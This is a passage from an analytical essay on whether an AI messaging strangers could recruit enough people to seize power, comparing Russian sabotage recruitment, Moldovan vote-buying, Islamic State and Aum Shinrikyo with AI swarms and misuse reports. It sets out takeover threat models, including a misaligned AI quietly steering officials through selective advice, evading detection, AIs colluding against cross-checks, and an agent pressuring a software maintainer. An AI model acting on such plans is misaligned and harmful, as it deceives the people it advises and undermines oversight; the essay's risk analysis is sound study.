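Russia seems to have tried something close to what the reply describes. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European governments expelled hundreds of Russian intelligence officers. Western officials say Russia then turned to paying people it found online, often through the messaging app Telegram, to spy, burn property and spread alarm in countries that support Ukraine. Moscow denies this.

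The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, and the think tank GLOBSEC count such cases together. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) lists 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026 and 172 people involved. About 95% had no formal tie to Russian intelligence. Nearly all wanted money, including most of the 26 who clearly supported the Kremlin. About 90% acted with at least one other person.

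These recruits could serve an agenda without sharing it. *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026) describes a March 2024 fire at a London warehouse that held aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. According to British investigators, the three people who lit it did not know they were working for Russia. The Moscow Times (2026) reports a larger case, in which at least 20 people in Lithuania and Poland faced terrorism-related charges over a single plot.

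Friends brought in some of the younger recruits, and some Ukrainian refugees heard from people they had known before the war, so not all of this began with cold contact. Accounts of the London case differ on who made first contact. Sahuquillo writes that the Russian paramilitary group Wagner reached the ringleader, Dylan Earl, over Telegram, while ICCT lists him among those who approached the Russian side themselves.

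Mass advertising finds some recruits. LRT's *Filming drones, burning jeeps in Lithuania. Behind Russia’s sabotage network* (2026) reports that Vot Tak, a Russian-language news outlet, found more than 20 million Telegram posts from roughly the first half of 2026 that disguised offers of sabotage as easy work. Since 2023, Ukraine has recorded more than 1,400 crimes that it attributes to the wider Russian campaign, about 800 of them in 2025. At the 2025 rate, half a year would bring about 400 crimes, or one for every 50,000 posts. This ratio is not a compliance rate, because the same people may have seen hundreds of posts and one post may have had hundreds of readers.

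Still, the Ukrainian cases show that some people will break the law because a stranger asks, at least when the stranger offers money during a war. The petition experiments had left open whether any sizeable group would. In the first five months of 2026, Ukrainian courts convicted people in 47 cases of sabotage or terrorism, 33 of which involved recruitment over Telegram.

Labour appears to limit this work, as it limits fraud. One recruiter told a Vot Tak reporter posing as a possible recruit that he spent 18 hours a day at his computer, received 100 to 150 messages daily, and was blamed by his superiors when workers made mistakes. He may have been exaggerating, but an AI could answer that many messages.

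The recruits' achievements are harder to judge. In the first ICCT and GLOBSEC count, which ran to July 2025, 89 of 110 incidents succeeded and 21 were foiled plots, according to United24 Media. But Novinite's *Wagner Operatives Recruited to Carry Out Sabotage Across Europe* reports that European security services say they have prevented more attacks than have succeeded. Both could be right if the services keep many foiled plots secret. The physical damage is often limited, but Kinga Redlowska, an expert on illicit finance quoted in RUSI's *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026), argues that even failed attacks create fear and drain security resources. No European government is known to have abandoned Ukraine because of this disruption.

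Poland's internal security service thinks Russia has become dissatisfied with recruits hired online for a single job. Russian services relied mainly on such people in 2023, according to the agency's report, as described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Poland warns Russia is moving from low-cost recruits to professional sabotage cells* (2026). In 2024 and 2025 they put more effort into closed cells drawn from organised crime, and preferred people with military or police experience. The agency reported 62 arrests in espionage cases, some of which concerned Belarus or China.

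If the Polish agency is right, Russia still wanted a few trained people for its more complex operations, even though it could recruit strangers in bulk. This counts against the idea that numbers alone would supply a capable team. But Russia also kept recruiting in bulk. Vot Tak found recruiters adding European targets to their standard offer as late as May 2026.

All these counts also leave out anyone who has not been found. In *Dismissing Russian Agents as ‘Disposable’ Misses How Espionage Works*, Riehle (2026) objects that the word "disposable" draws attention away from agents who remain undetected and are moving on to harder tasks. In *Russia’s low-level agents*, a study of 145 people, Schuurman (2026) found that more than a third had worked on several operations and more than a quarter in several countries. Their networks were hierarchical and compartmentalized, as we would expect from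 the ten-role example. So some recruits become more useful with time, and the most successful of them may be missing from the data.

### Paid voters in Moldova

A much larger network worked towards a single day in October 2024, when Moldovans voted for a president and on whether to write the goal of joining the European Union into their constitution. Police said a group linked to Ilan Shor, a fugitive businessman living in Russia, had drawn about 138,000 citizens into a vote-buying scheme since April, DW reported. The country has about 2.6 million people. Shor said the payments were legal, and Russia denied interfering.

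The planner could direct this network from the centre and at short notice. According to the European Press Prize, two undercover reporters joined it, and one did not learn which candidate to vote for until the day before the election. On polling day, the organisers pressed her to vote No in the referendum.

The Yes side won with about 50.4% of the vote, a margin of about 10,500 votes. If about 5,300 Yes voters had chosen No, the referendum would have failed. That is less than 4% of the number of people in the network. Nobody knows how many votes the payments changed. The ballot was secret, so recruits could take the money and vote as they liked, and many of them probably already opposed joining the EU.

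Like the Romanian election of the same autumn, the referendum shows that a human operation may come close to producing a major political result. But a No majority would have blocked a constitutional change without giving Shor control of the government. The pro-European president, Maia Sandu, won a second term that November, and her party kept its majority in the parliamentary election of September 2025, when the authorities again accused Shor's network of buying votes.

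Cold contact accounted for only a small part of the network's growth. Radio Moldova describes a hierarchy of territorial leaders, activists, local chairpersons and sympathisers. Shor already had a political party, which Moldova banned in 2023. PRO TV Chișinău's *Fostul lider al fostului Partid Politic „Șor” din Telenești* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, part of the illegal money the party took in 2022 went to people who attended its protests, and that a court has jailed one of the party's former regional heads for four years.

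The network was also expensive. The total in bne IntelliNews' *Russia allegedly spent $39mn to buy votes in Moldova* comes to about $280 per recruit. Moldova's prime minister later put Russian spending on the two votes at nearly €200 million, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia spends nearly $220 million to rig Moldova's election, EU referendum*. That would be about €1,450 per recruit if all of it had gone to them. An AI could save on organisers, but it would still need money to pay recruits.

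The network was too large to hide, but most of its members had little to fear. By late October 2024 police had identified more than 520 people involved in the vote-buying. In July 2026 a court convicted three people exposed by one of the undercover reporters, including a pensioner in her seventies, but suspended all three prison sentences. Ion (2026) reports in *Condamnări în dosarul coruperii electorale* that prosecutors planned to appeal the sentences as too lenient. People closer to Shor have often escaped. Calmis found in *Șor și cei 40 de complici* that at least 17 of the 40 accomplices tried in Moldova left the country before they were convicted.

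A planner whose recruits face suspended sentences can survive being reported many times, unlike the planner in the ten-role example. This planner also needed many votes rather than a complete team, and because votes add up, a missing voter does not spoil the others' work.

### Recruits who believed

People can be paid to do a task, but some groups have persuaded recruits to give up their whole lives. Around 40,000 foreigners from some 80 countries joined Islamic State, the jihadist group that ruled much of Iraq and Syria in the mid-2010s. Its online propaganda reached people worldwide, and its members talked individually with many who responded. But friends, relatives and local preachers recruited a large share of those who went, and many others sought out the group themselves, so fewer than 40,000 were strangers won over by messages.

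Among the cases here, Islamic State came closest to holding a state. It governed and taxed millions of people. But it had grown out of an Iraqi insurgency with experienced local commanders, and most of the foreigners who joined arrived after the war had begun. They served as fighters, doctors, engineers and propagandists in an organisation that could feed, train and punish them. Local ground forces and a US-led coalition took its last territory in March 2019. Many of the foreigners had died by then, and thousands ended up in prisons and camps.

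Islamic State's supporters in Europe mostly did not form teams. START InSight (2026), a research group that tracks jihadist violence, recorded 221 incidents in Europe between 2014 and 2023 and attributes 77 of them to Islamic State. The 221 incidents involved 271 attackers, or about 1.2 per incident. The attackers shared enemies and often a cause, but rarely divided tasks among themselves. The Paris attacks of November 2015, which killed 130 people, were an exception, and several of those attackers had fought together in Syria.

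We cannot easily say how many supporters the police missed. GLOBSEC's *European Jihad* covers 326 European jihadis from 2015, 199 of whom were later convicted, but it includes only people who had been arrested or expelled or had died, so it leaves out those who escaped notice.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, is the closest match to the ten-role example. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, including chemists, doctors and engineers, and its leader, Shoko Asahara, directed them towards a single goal. Members released nerve agent in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than 20 people and injuring thousands. Asahara had also tried to win power legally, but all 25 of the movement's candidates lost in the 1990 parliamentary election.

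Aum filled its technical roles but came no nearer to governing Japan. Police raided its premises two days after the Tokyo attack, nearly 200 members went on trial, and Japan executed Asahara and 12 others in 2018. Most followers had not known about the weapons. The movement recruited through books, yoga classes and personal contacts, then moved its most committed members into communes where it controlled their daily lives. It would be hard for an AI to do the same through messages alone.

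### How much of the reply survives

All four operations directed their recruits towards a common goal, so a single agenda does not distinguish an AI from human operators in general, only from the fraud gangs, whose victims never form a following. Anyone who includes these cases in the reference class has to explain why an AI with one agenda would succeed where a great power, a rich fugitive, a jihadist army and a violent religious movement did not.

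A single agenda seems to have helped in some cases. Shor's network came within a few thousand votes of blocking a constitutional change, and Aum's chemists did far more harm together than they could have done separately. But a single agenda seems to raise the fourth factor most when the planner already has an organisation, money or territory, so it is hard to separate the effect of coordination from that of those resources.

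Defenders of the worry can still argue that each human campaign had a single planner in name only. Russian services work through intermediaries, and Novinite reports that using Wagner's people in this role reduces competence and secrecy. Moldova's network had several ranks of local organisers. An AI that spoke to every recruit directly would not lose information between ranks, and it could remember who had which skill. This claim is better and more specific than "one agenda". It concerns the work of supervising people, so it extends the labour reply to the period after recruitment.

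But better supervision would not have removed the main obstacles in these cases. It would not have let Shor see how people voted, stopped the police from finding Aum or defeated the armies that fought Islamic State. Paid recruits also keep their own agendas. Someone who lights a fire for money may tell the police about it in exchange for a shorter sentence, however well the planner organised the work.

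### Coordinating AIs and coordinating people

The best-known warning about coordinated AI concerns a different problem, in which groups of AI agents run false online identities. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in January 2026) describes agents that would keep their identities and memories over time, pursue shared objectives while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, work across several platforms and need little human oversight. One operator could run thousands of them.

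Schroeder and colleagues expect the greatest danger to come from fake agreement. People take cues from what others around them seem to believe, so many apparently independent voices could make a fringe view look like common opinion. An AI swarm might also harass a politician or journalist until they withdrew from public life, or spread doubts about courts and election authorities. It could run huge numbers of small experiments and repeat whatever worked.

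The article is a forecast. It cites experiments on parts of the process but does not measure a swarm's effect on anyone's beliefs or behaviour, and Schroeder and colleagues describe their pathways to harm as "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms and governments respond. They cite the same study of Russian posts on Twitter as the sceptics, but argue that human operators were too slow and costly to adapt, whereas a swarm could map social networks and join the communities it wanted to influence. If so, its messages would not go mainly to people who already agreed with them, but nobody has yet shown this at scale.

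The third reply is about coordinating people, but a swarm is made up of AI agents. Agents under one operator don't need wages and have no families to worry about. They may still fail to work together, and Schroeder and colleagues warn that large groups of agents could develop their own norms and abandon the limits their designers set. But an operator can replace a faulty agent in moments, while a human recruit who backs out may be the only one with the necessary key or job. Showing that AI agents can coordinate posts would therefore be weak evidence that they could get ten strangers to carry out a plan.

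A swarm of AI agents could have several apparent strangers vouch for a request to someone who doubted it, which might raise the share of people who comply. The agents could also fill some of the roles themselves. If they did the translation, accounting and other desk work in six of the ten roles, the planner would need people for only four. With 1,000 compliers and roles that each suit 1 in 1,000 people, the chance of filling all four is 16%, compared with 1% for all ten. If each person does the job 90% of the time, the chance that everyone does it rises from 35% with ten people to 66% with four. But the remaining roles would be those that need physical presence, a key or an official position, and these may well be the hardest to fill.

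## What has AI outreach achieved so far?

People already use AI to contact strangers, so there is a short record to compare with that of human-run campaigns. In most known cases, a person or government chose the aim and used AI for part of the work. Cases where an AI itself chose whom to write to and what to say are closer to the original worry, but they are fewer and smaller.

### Is AI fraud 4.5 times as profitable?

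In March 2026 INTERPOL announced that "AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods". The announcement gave no source, and Help Net Security reported the claim only as something investigators believe. The number probably comes from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Two months earlier, its head of cyber threat intelligence, Jacqueline Burns Koven, had testified to a US Senate committee that scams linked to sellers of AI tools took an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for other scams (Burns Koven 2026, *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*).

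Those figures are revenue, so they can't show which scams were more profitable. The way Chainalysis sorted the scams is a bigger problem. It identified scams that had sent cryptocurrency to Chinese sellers of face-swapping software, deepfakes and language models, and compared them with the rest. But Burns Koven acknowledges that many scams buy AI through ordinary payment channels, which Chainalysis can't see, so many of the rest use AI too. All the scam-compound insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI said they used ChatGPT, and a gang that paid for it by card would be counted as not using AI.

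Bigger gangs may also buy more tools. According to the same testimony, scams that used phishing kits, which are ready-made packages for building fake websites, took 688 times as much money as regular scams. Scams that bought social media accounts in bulk took 238 times as much. It is more likely that large professional gangs need kits and accounts, while lone amateurs don't, than that these tools multiply a scam's takings by that much. The same could be true of AI, which has by far the weakest link with revenue of the three.

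Burns Koven nevertheless attributes the difference largely to AI. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* goes further, describing "the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them". But Chainalysis compared different operations and did not track any one operation before and after that operation adopted AI.

The testimony suggests that the extra money came from more payments rather than larger ones. The median AI-linked scam took $4,838 a day, 9.3 times the median of $518 for the others. AI-linked scams received an average of 35.1 payments a day, 9.0 times the average of 3.89 for the others. The typical payment therefore seems to have been about the same size in both groups, although mixing medians and averages makes this comparison rough. We would expect that pattern if AI had relaxed the labour limit and let each gang handle more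 victims, but also if the AI-linked gangs had nine times the staff.

The industry's total takings are another rough check. Burns Koven reports that cryptocurrency scams took more than $12 billion in each of the past five years and an estimated $17 billion in 2025. If AI had multiplied most gangs' takings by 4.5, the total should have grown far more, unless the gangs were competing for the same victims. UNODC's regional estimate of losses, which is not limited to cryptocurrency, has grown faster. AI may well have made fraud more profitable, but we can't infer how much from the 4.5 figure.

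OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam it calls Date Bait, which used both AI and human staff. The scammers, very likely in Cambodia, bought social media adverts for a fake dating agency and aimed them at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The adverts led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, asked each man what sort of woman and relationship he wanted, and sent him to Telegram. There, staff using ChatGPT worked alongside automated replies. A "mentor" then took over and pressed him to pay for a series of increasingly expensive tasks. The scammers also used ChatGPT to write daily reports listing how much they hoped to take from each victim in the final demand.

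OpenAI thinks the network probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. The scammers' own messages suggest that it took thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this. That income would make it fairly typical of Chainalysis's AI-linked group. The network still had a reception team and a supervisor team. Its victims had also clicked on an advert, so the chatbot never had to get a reply to an unsolicited message. OpenAI judges that the targeted adverts were a key reason people responded.

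### A propaganda site before and after AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares a propaganda site before and after it began using AI. The site, DC Weekly, posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. At first it copied stories from sources such as The Gateway Pundit, a partisan American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT, often changing little more than the name of the source. From 20 September 2023 it used AI to reword stories from Fox News and Russian state media. Some of these stories still contained notes from the AI model, which helped the researchers date the change. One named OpenAI's GPT-3, and others revealed instructions to be cynical about NATO or to favour Donald Trump.

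The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, excluding a lull in the two months before the switch that would have exaggerated the increase. The site also covered a wider range of subjects, and its operators had the AI score possible source articles for importance, presumably to help them choose. The researchers drew ten articles on the war in Ukraine from each period and tested them on 880 American adults. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The older articles did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

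AI therefore seems to have let the operators publish more without losing persuasiveness. But they had already avoided most of the work of writing by copying other people's articles. With AI, they could also take a mainstream story and give it their own slant. Wack and colleagues can't rule out that something else changed at the site in the same weeks. They showed the articles to 880 survey participants but didn't measure the site's audience, so their study doesn't show whether publishing 2.4 times as many articles reached more people.

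DC Weekly did reach a large audience at least once, when it helped spread an invented story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated the story on social media. But Wack and colleagues describe such stories as carefully crafted, and think the thousands of reworded articles served mainly to make the site look genuine. Much of the yacht story's reach also came from people who already had followers.

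The BBC and Clemson University exposed the site in December 2023. The operators lost a website that they could cheaply replace, and within months very similar sites appeared, posing as local outlets in other American cities.

### What the AI companies have caught

Companies that provide AI models can see what people running scams and influence operations ask for, which outside researchers rarely can. OpenAI reviewed the operations it had recently shut down and concluded that AI-generated content alone did not determine how well they did. In an operation it calls Fish Food, some AI-written posts drew tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch drew almost none. OpenAI thinks much of the difference came from the popularity of the accounts that posted them. This supports the attention argument, because posts from one batch should be similar in quality.

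Other operations reached almost nobody. One spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI found that most of the operation's posts had little or no visible engagement, and that the claims did not spread beyond X or attract any genuine account with a large following. CyberScoop reported that analysts at Meta also saw little sign of real users sharing the fake news outlets of Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that was an early experiment with AI.

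Some operators seem to have recognised that they still have to find readers for the posts ChatGPT writes. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that the company banned two groups of accounts, both probably from China. One of them joined the American argument over data centres. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts and to help automate their work across several platforms. They also invented American and Chinese immigrant characters to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. OpenAI found that the data-centre group had studied Facebook's recommendation and advertising systems, and planned to combine ordinary posts with paid adverts while testing which topics drew responses and from which audiences.

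They might also try to look like a trustworthy source. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an "expert community".

The largest operation that OpenAI describes still relies on human staff. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT edit progress reports on what the user called "cyber special operations" against critics of the government at home and abroad. The reports suggest that the operation had at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and ran AI models on its own equipment. The operators filed false complaints against dissidents' accounts, forged documents and impersonated US officials. Most of this was meant to silence people, so counting views or converts would not measure its success. The user also asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign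 against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the operators seem to have gone ahead without it.

That refusal shows one limit of these reports. Operators who run a model on private equipment or disguise their work well may never appear in them. The low engagement they describe is evidence about operations careless enough to get caught. The companies also usually learn more about what operators wrote than about what readers did afterwards.

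The clearest success targeted a small number of people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a spying operation, apparently run by the Russian state, against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its automated workflows gathered information about targets, registered web domains, sent phishing emails and watched for recipients who fell for them. During the phishing, the human operator stepped in mainly to revise the AI's instructions. The operation tricked people into giving it access to their email accounts and took mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office.

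This operation didn't need a huge audience because each person who complied was valuable to it. But the recipients were deceived into a single careless act, and none knowingly agreed to help, so the case provides little evidence about whether an AI could recruit willing accomplices.

Anthropic's cases also involved weaker models than the best now available. The company found no misuse of its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes, except in one case where someone tried to copy a model's abilities. Better models might write better emails, but most of the failures above came from a lack of audience, which better writing alone would not fix.

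### When an AI contacts people on its own

INTERPOL says AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps without asking a person at each one, can plan and run an entire fraud. Its announcement gives no count of cases in which they have done so.

Open experiments are easier to assess. In AI Village, run by the non-profit Sage, several AI agents get their own computers, a shared chat and a goal, while the public watches online. In spring 2025 the agents raised about $2,000 for charity. They then wrote a story and tried to get 100 people to celebrate it in person, and 23 came to a park in San Francisco. Viewers could talk to the agents and offer help, so neither result shows how strangers respond to cold contact. Later that year, agents in the project tried to send about 300 emails to charities and journalists, but had made up most of the addresses.

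Inventing an address is a basic error, and these results are not a reliable guide to what newer agents can do. They do show that a few people will give money or turn up for an AI that is open about being one. People may respond differently when an agent asks for something they are reluctant to give. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that an agent under test had pressured a software maintainer, who refused.

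Experiments of this size are also far too small to find people who would comply if they are as rare as 1 in 100,000. Nobody could openly run a large enough experiment if it meant asking a million strangers to steal files.

### People who open the conversation themselves

Most people now meet AI by opening a chatbot themselves, with a question they want answered, rather than through cold contact like this. More than a billion people do so each week. If such an AI had an aim of its own, we could not rely much on the attention argument or on people's usual suspicion of strangers to protect them.

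But people would soon notice if an AI made a strange request to a billion users. At the rates in the opening example, 10,000 users would comply, but the request would also prompt about 100,000 reports, and the company that runs the chatbot could retrain the model or switch it off. An AI would be harder to catch if it tried to influence a few important people through advice that looked normal.

The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* makes this argument about governments. It assumes AIs that do every kind of remote work better than people, are trying hard to spread particular falsehoods, and face no special safeguards. Governments have already begun using AI in their work. In January 2026, for example, the US defence secretary announced that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network.

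In the essay's main example, an AI tries to get a politician to stop trusting a longtime adviser. The politician has learned to listen to the AI after dismissing its concerns about an infrastructure bill and then watching the state spend $40 million on emergency repairs. The AI now says the adviser is secretly working against the politician. A think-tank report written with AI seems to show that the adviser's past suggestions were poor, and the politician receives emails from voters, some of them fake, demanding action on an issue the adviser had said to ignore. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the AI supplies the weakest it can find. The politician has no particular reason to doubt the claim about the adviser more than the many surprising claims that turned out to be true.

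An AI with a record of useful advice doesn't need to be an unusually gifted talker. It might rarely need to lie, since it could emphasise some evidence and leave out the rest. The author expects officials who check everything to work more slowly than rivals who don't, and to lose out to them. The argument covers only beliefs slightly outside what people would normally accept, and the author does not think an AI could convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3.

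A commenter gives a British example of officials trusting AI too readily. Police banned Israeli fans from a football match and cited evidence that an AI had invented, including an earlier visit by the team that never took place. The AI was not trying to deceive anyone, which suggests that a false claim can influence an official decision without any skill at persuasion. But the mistake became public, and the police chief apologised.

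Another commenter objects that governments already have trusted advisers with aims of their own. Technical experts often exaggerate the threats they study or let their politics influence their advice. Politicians sometimes trust them too much or too little, yet democracies have survived. The commenter expects problems with AI advisers to be roughly similar, unless the world becomes so confusing that leaders can't follow events even with help from advisers who disagree. Developers would probably also restrict what their AIs said on the biggest questions.

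This objection has the same form as the argument from scams, but it uses a better reference class because advisers, unlike scammers, start with their listener's trust and often keep it for years. The essay's reply is that advisers have been kept in check because they could influence only a few decision-makers, who still mostly judged for themselves whether the advice was true. An AI could advise many offices at once, and could also summarise the documents and conversations that officials would use to check its advice.

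How much this matters depends on whether the checks remain independent. Suppose a minister asks three people about a false claim, and each would wrongly confirm it 10% of the time. If they judge separately, all three will confirm it only 1 time in 1,000. If they all repeat the answer of one AI that is wrong 10% of the time, all three will confirm it 1 time in 10. If the AI is trying to mislead the minister, their agreement is no evidence that the claim is true. Competing AIs could restore some independence, and one proposal is to place them where they can catch each other's lies. But they might collude, or never see each other's work.

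The commenter also asked what catastrophic decision an AI could bring about that human advisers could not. The author had no single decision in mind, but suggested that many smaller ones, such as dismissing a good adviser, might together be catastrophic. The commenter then accepted that officials would be strongly tempted to defer to AIs as capable as the essay assumes, but thought this would be because of the AIs' competence, not their persuasiveness.

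## How far can a human record limit a different kind of operator?

An AI that wrote to millions of strangers would partly resemble a scam gang, a propaganda unit and a revolutionary party. Those three have very different records of taking power, so any forecast for the AI depends on which one we compare it to.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alan Hájek, in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too*, points out that the probability of an event can change depending on how we classify it. A 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons has one chance of reaching 80 when classed as a smoker and another when classed as a runner. Philosophers usually see this as a problem for frequentists, who define probability as how often something happens in a class of cases. Hájek argues that the other main accounts of probability have their own versions of it, including the subjectivist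 account, in which a probability is a person's degree of belief. If he is right, a sceptic can't escape the problem by calling a low estimate a personal judgement.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can keep the problem small for people who make many predictions at once, though they can't solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million customers can check its groupings against what later happens to them, but there haven't been enough attempted takeovers to do the same.

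### Forecasting from similar cases

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that planners focus on the details of their own project and give too little attention to how similar projects turned out. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes a remedy called reference class forecasting. The forecaster finds a class of similar past projects, works out the spread of their results, and places the new project within that spread. The class must be large enough to be statistically meaningful but narrow enough for a fair comparison.

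Kahneman was once on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members guessed they needed 18 to 30 months. A colleague then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The team finished eight years later.

The expert's forecast from past cases also depended on whether this team was better than the earlier ones, and he saw no reason to think it was. People who worry about AI outreach would answer differently, because they think cheap labour, tailoring and a single agenda set AI apart from its human predecessors.

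The method has worked best on subjects like transport. Flyvbjerg reports that rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than forecast and attracted about half the expected passengers. Planners have decades of data on such projects, and engineers build new railways much as they built earlier ones. He thinks the method helps most when a project is new to its planners but uses familiar technology. He concedes that unfamiliar technology makes it harder to choose the right class, and that the method may miss unprecedented outcomes. Both problems arise with AI outreach. If premise 3 is true, a takeover by contact alone would have no precedent, so a forecast based on past cases would miss it even if it were imminent.

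Sceptics can still use the method to check vivid stories. A story in which an AI recruits an accountant, then a courier, then somebody with a key can seem more likely than it is, because each step sounds plausible even though any of them could fail. In past conspiracies, steps like these often did fail.

### When is a comparison only an analogy?

Forecasters call a prediction based on similar cases the "outside view" and one based on the details of the case the "inside view". In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) complains that people who discuss AI now use "outside view" for many other things, such as extending a trend, deferring to experts, or feeling that an idea sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a comparison with similar cases, while in the rest people rely on the method's good reputation without the evidence behind it. He would have people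 drop the phrase and name the method they are using.

Kokotajlo describes an analogy as a reference class with lower standards, since the sample can be small and the similarities weak. The argument from scams is an analogy in this sense, because it compares AI with a modest number of human operations that had different aims, most of which did not include taking power. An analogy can still be good evidence, but forecasters have less reason to trust it than data on hundreds of railways and roads.

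A critical reviewer argued under the essay that misuse is a poor reason to abandon the term "outside view", and that remembering to take the outside view had often improved the reviewer's own judgement. The reviewer would only ask people to pause and consider saying what they mean. Kokotajlo found this sensible but stood by his stronger advice. Another commenter still uses "outside view" for reasoning from patterns and "inside view" for reasoning from mechanisms. The sceptic's argument rests mostly on a pattern, while the replies to it describe mechanisms. A pattern is a good guide only while the mechanisms behind it stay in place, so if the cost of labour helped cause the human failures, removing that cost makes those failures weaker evidence about AI.

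### What can a hundred failures rule out?

Even if we accept the sceptic's reference class, a record with no successes rules out less than it seems to. Assume that every campaign has the same chance *p* of gaining decisive power and that campaigns are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others. The chance that *n* campaigns all fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians set the 95% upper limit at the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

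*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large*

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended 3/*n* to surgeons who claimed no deaths in a series of operations. The shortcut works for *n* above 30, so the table gives exact values for smaller *n*.

| Independent campaigns, all failures | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
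|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A hundred failed campaigns are consistent with a success rate of 3%. At that rate, the next hundred would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success. This matters because AI would make campaigns cheaper, so there would probably be more of them.

Real campaigns don't satisfy either assumption. Scam syndicates use the same suppliers, copy each other's methods and hide from the same governments, so a hundred compounds may provide little more evidence than ten independent ones would. Ten failures are consistent with a success rate as high as 26%. The campaigns also didn't all have the same chance of gaining power, because most didn't aim to. If only five of the hundred aimed to change who governed a country, those five failures would be consistent with a success rate as high as 45% among campaigns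 with that aim. Counting billions of scam messages wouldn't enlarge the sample, because none of them was an attempt to take over a state.

However, these limits are not estimates, and the sceptic can fairly object that nobody should expect 3 in 100 propaganda campaigns to capture a country. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how to include a prior, which is what we believed before seeing the data. If the prior is equivalent to having seen *a* successes in *m* campaigns, the expected success rate after *n* failures is *a/(m + n)*.

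A sceptic whose prior is equivalent to seeing one success in 1,000 campaigns would lower their estimate only slightly after a hundred failures, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,100. Someone who began by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would end at 1 in 102. These estimates differ by a factor of nearly eleven, although both people saw the same failures. Most of the sceptic's confidence therefore came from the prior, not the record.

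### Evidence about one thing, forecasts about another

A medical example in Winkler and colleagues' paper shows how the human record could inform a forecast about AI. Contrast agents are substances that make scans clearer. One that radiologists had long used caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent had caused none in its first 167 patients, so the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on its risk at 1.8%.

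Winkler and colleagues instead used the old agent's risk as their prior estimate for the new one and allowed a 5% chance that the new agent was more than five times as dangerous. This gave the prior the same weight as observing 28 patients on the new agent, regardless of how many thousands had received the old one. Adding the 167 real patients lowered the expected risk to 0.022%.

Human outreach corresponds to the old agent and AI outreach to the new one. The 3/n limit applies only to further campaigns of the kind we counted, so we can't use a hundred human failures to set that limit for an AI. The failures can still inform our starting guess, but their weight should depend on how different we think AI could be. Somebody who thinks an AI might be a hundred times as effective as a troll farm should give them far less weight than somebody who thinks it could be at most twice as effective. The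 radiologists also had 167 patients who had received the new agent, whereas nobody has a comparable series of AI campaigns that set out to take power.

### Scammers or revolutionaries?

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* instead draws on the examples of Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte to propose that an AI could back a portfolio of human proxies. Revolutionary movements may rarely succeed, but some clearly do. If 1 serious movement in 100 took power, an AI that backed 100 of them would have a 63% chance of at least one success, assuming that their results were independent and its help did not reduce their chances.

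The essay answers the objection that even dictators had to work within limits set by other people. It argues that they could order their subjects to build weapons and infrastructure, that Stalin got an atomic bomb, and that an AI planning to do without humans would need no more power than this. But decisive power, as defined here, also has to be irreversible. Foreign armies removed Bonaparte and Hitler, and of the three regimes only Lenin's lasted for generations. So even dictators, a more favourable set of cases, provide few clear examples of decisive power. Temporary control might still be enough for an AI that used the time to build machines to replace its human helpers.

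An AI that backed such people would resemble the outsiders who have sponsored revolutionaries more than the people it backed. During the First World War, Germany supported Irish, Indian and Russian revolutionaries to weaken its enemies. The Irish rising of 1916 and the plots in India failed. In April 1917 Germany let Lenin cross its territory by train on his way back to Russia, and within a year his government had made peace on German terms.

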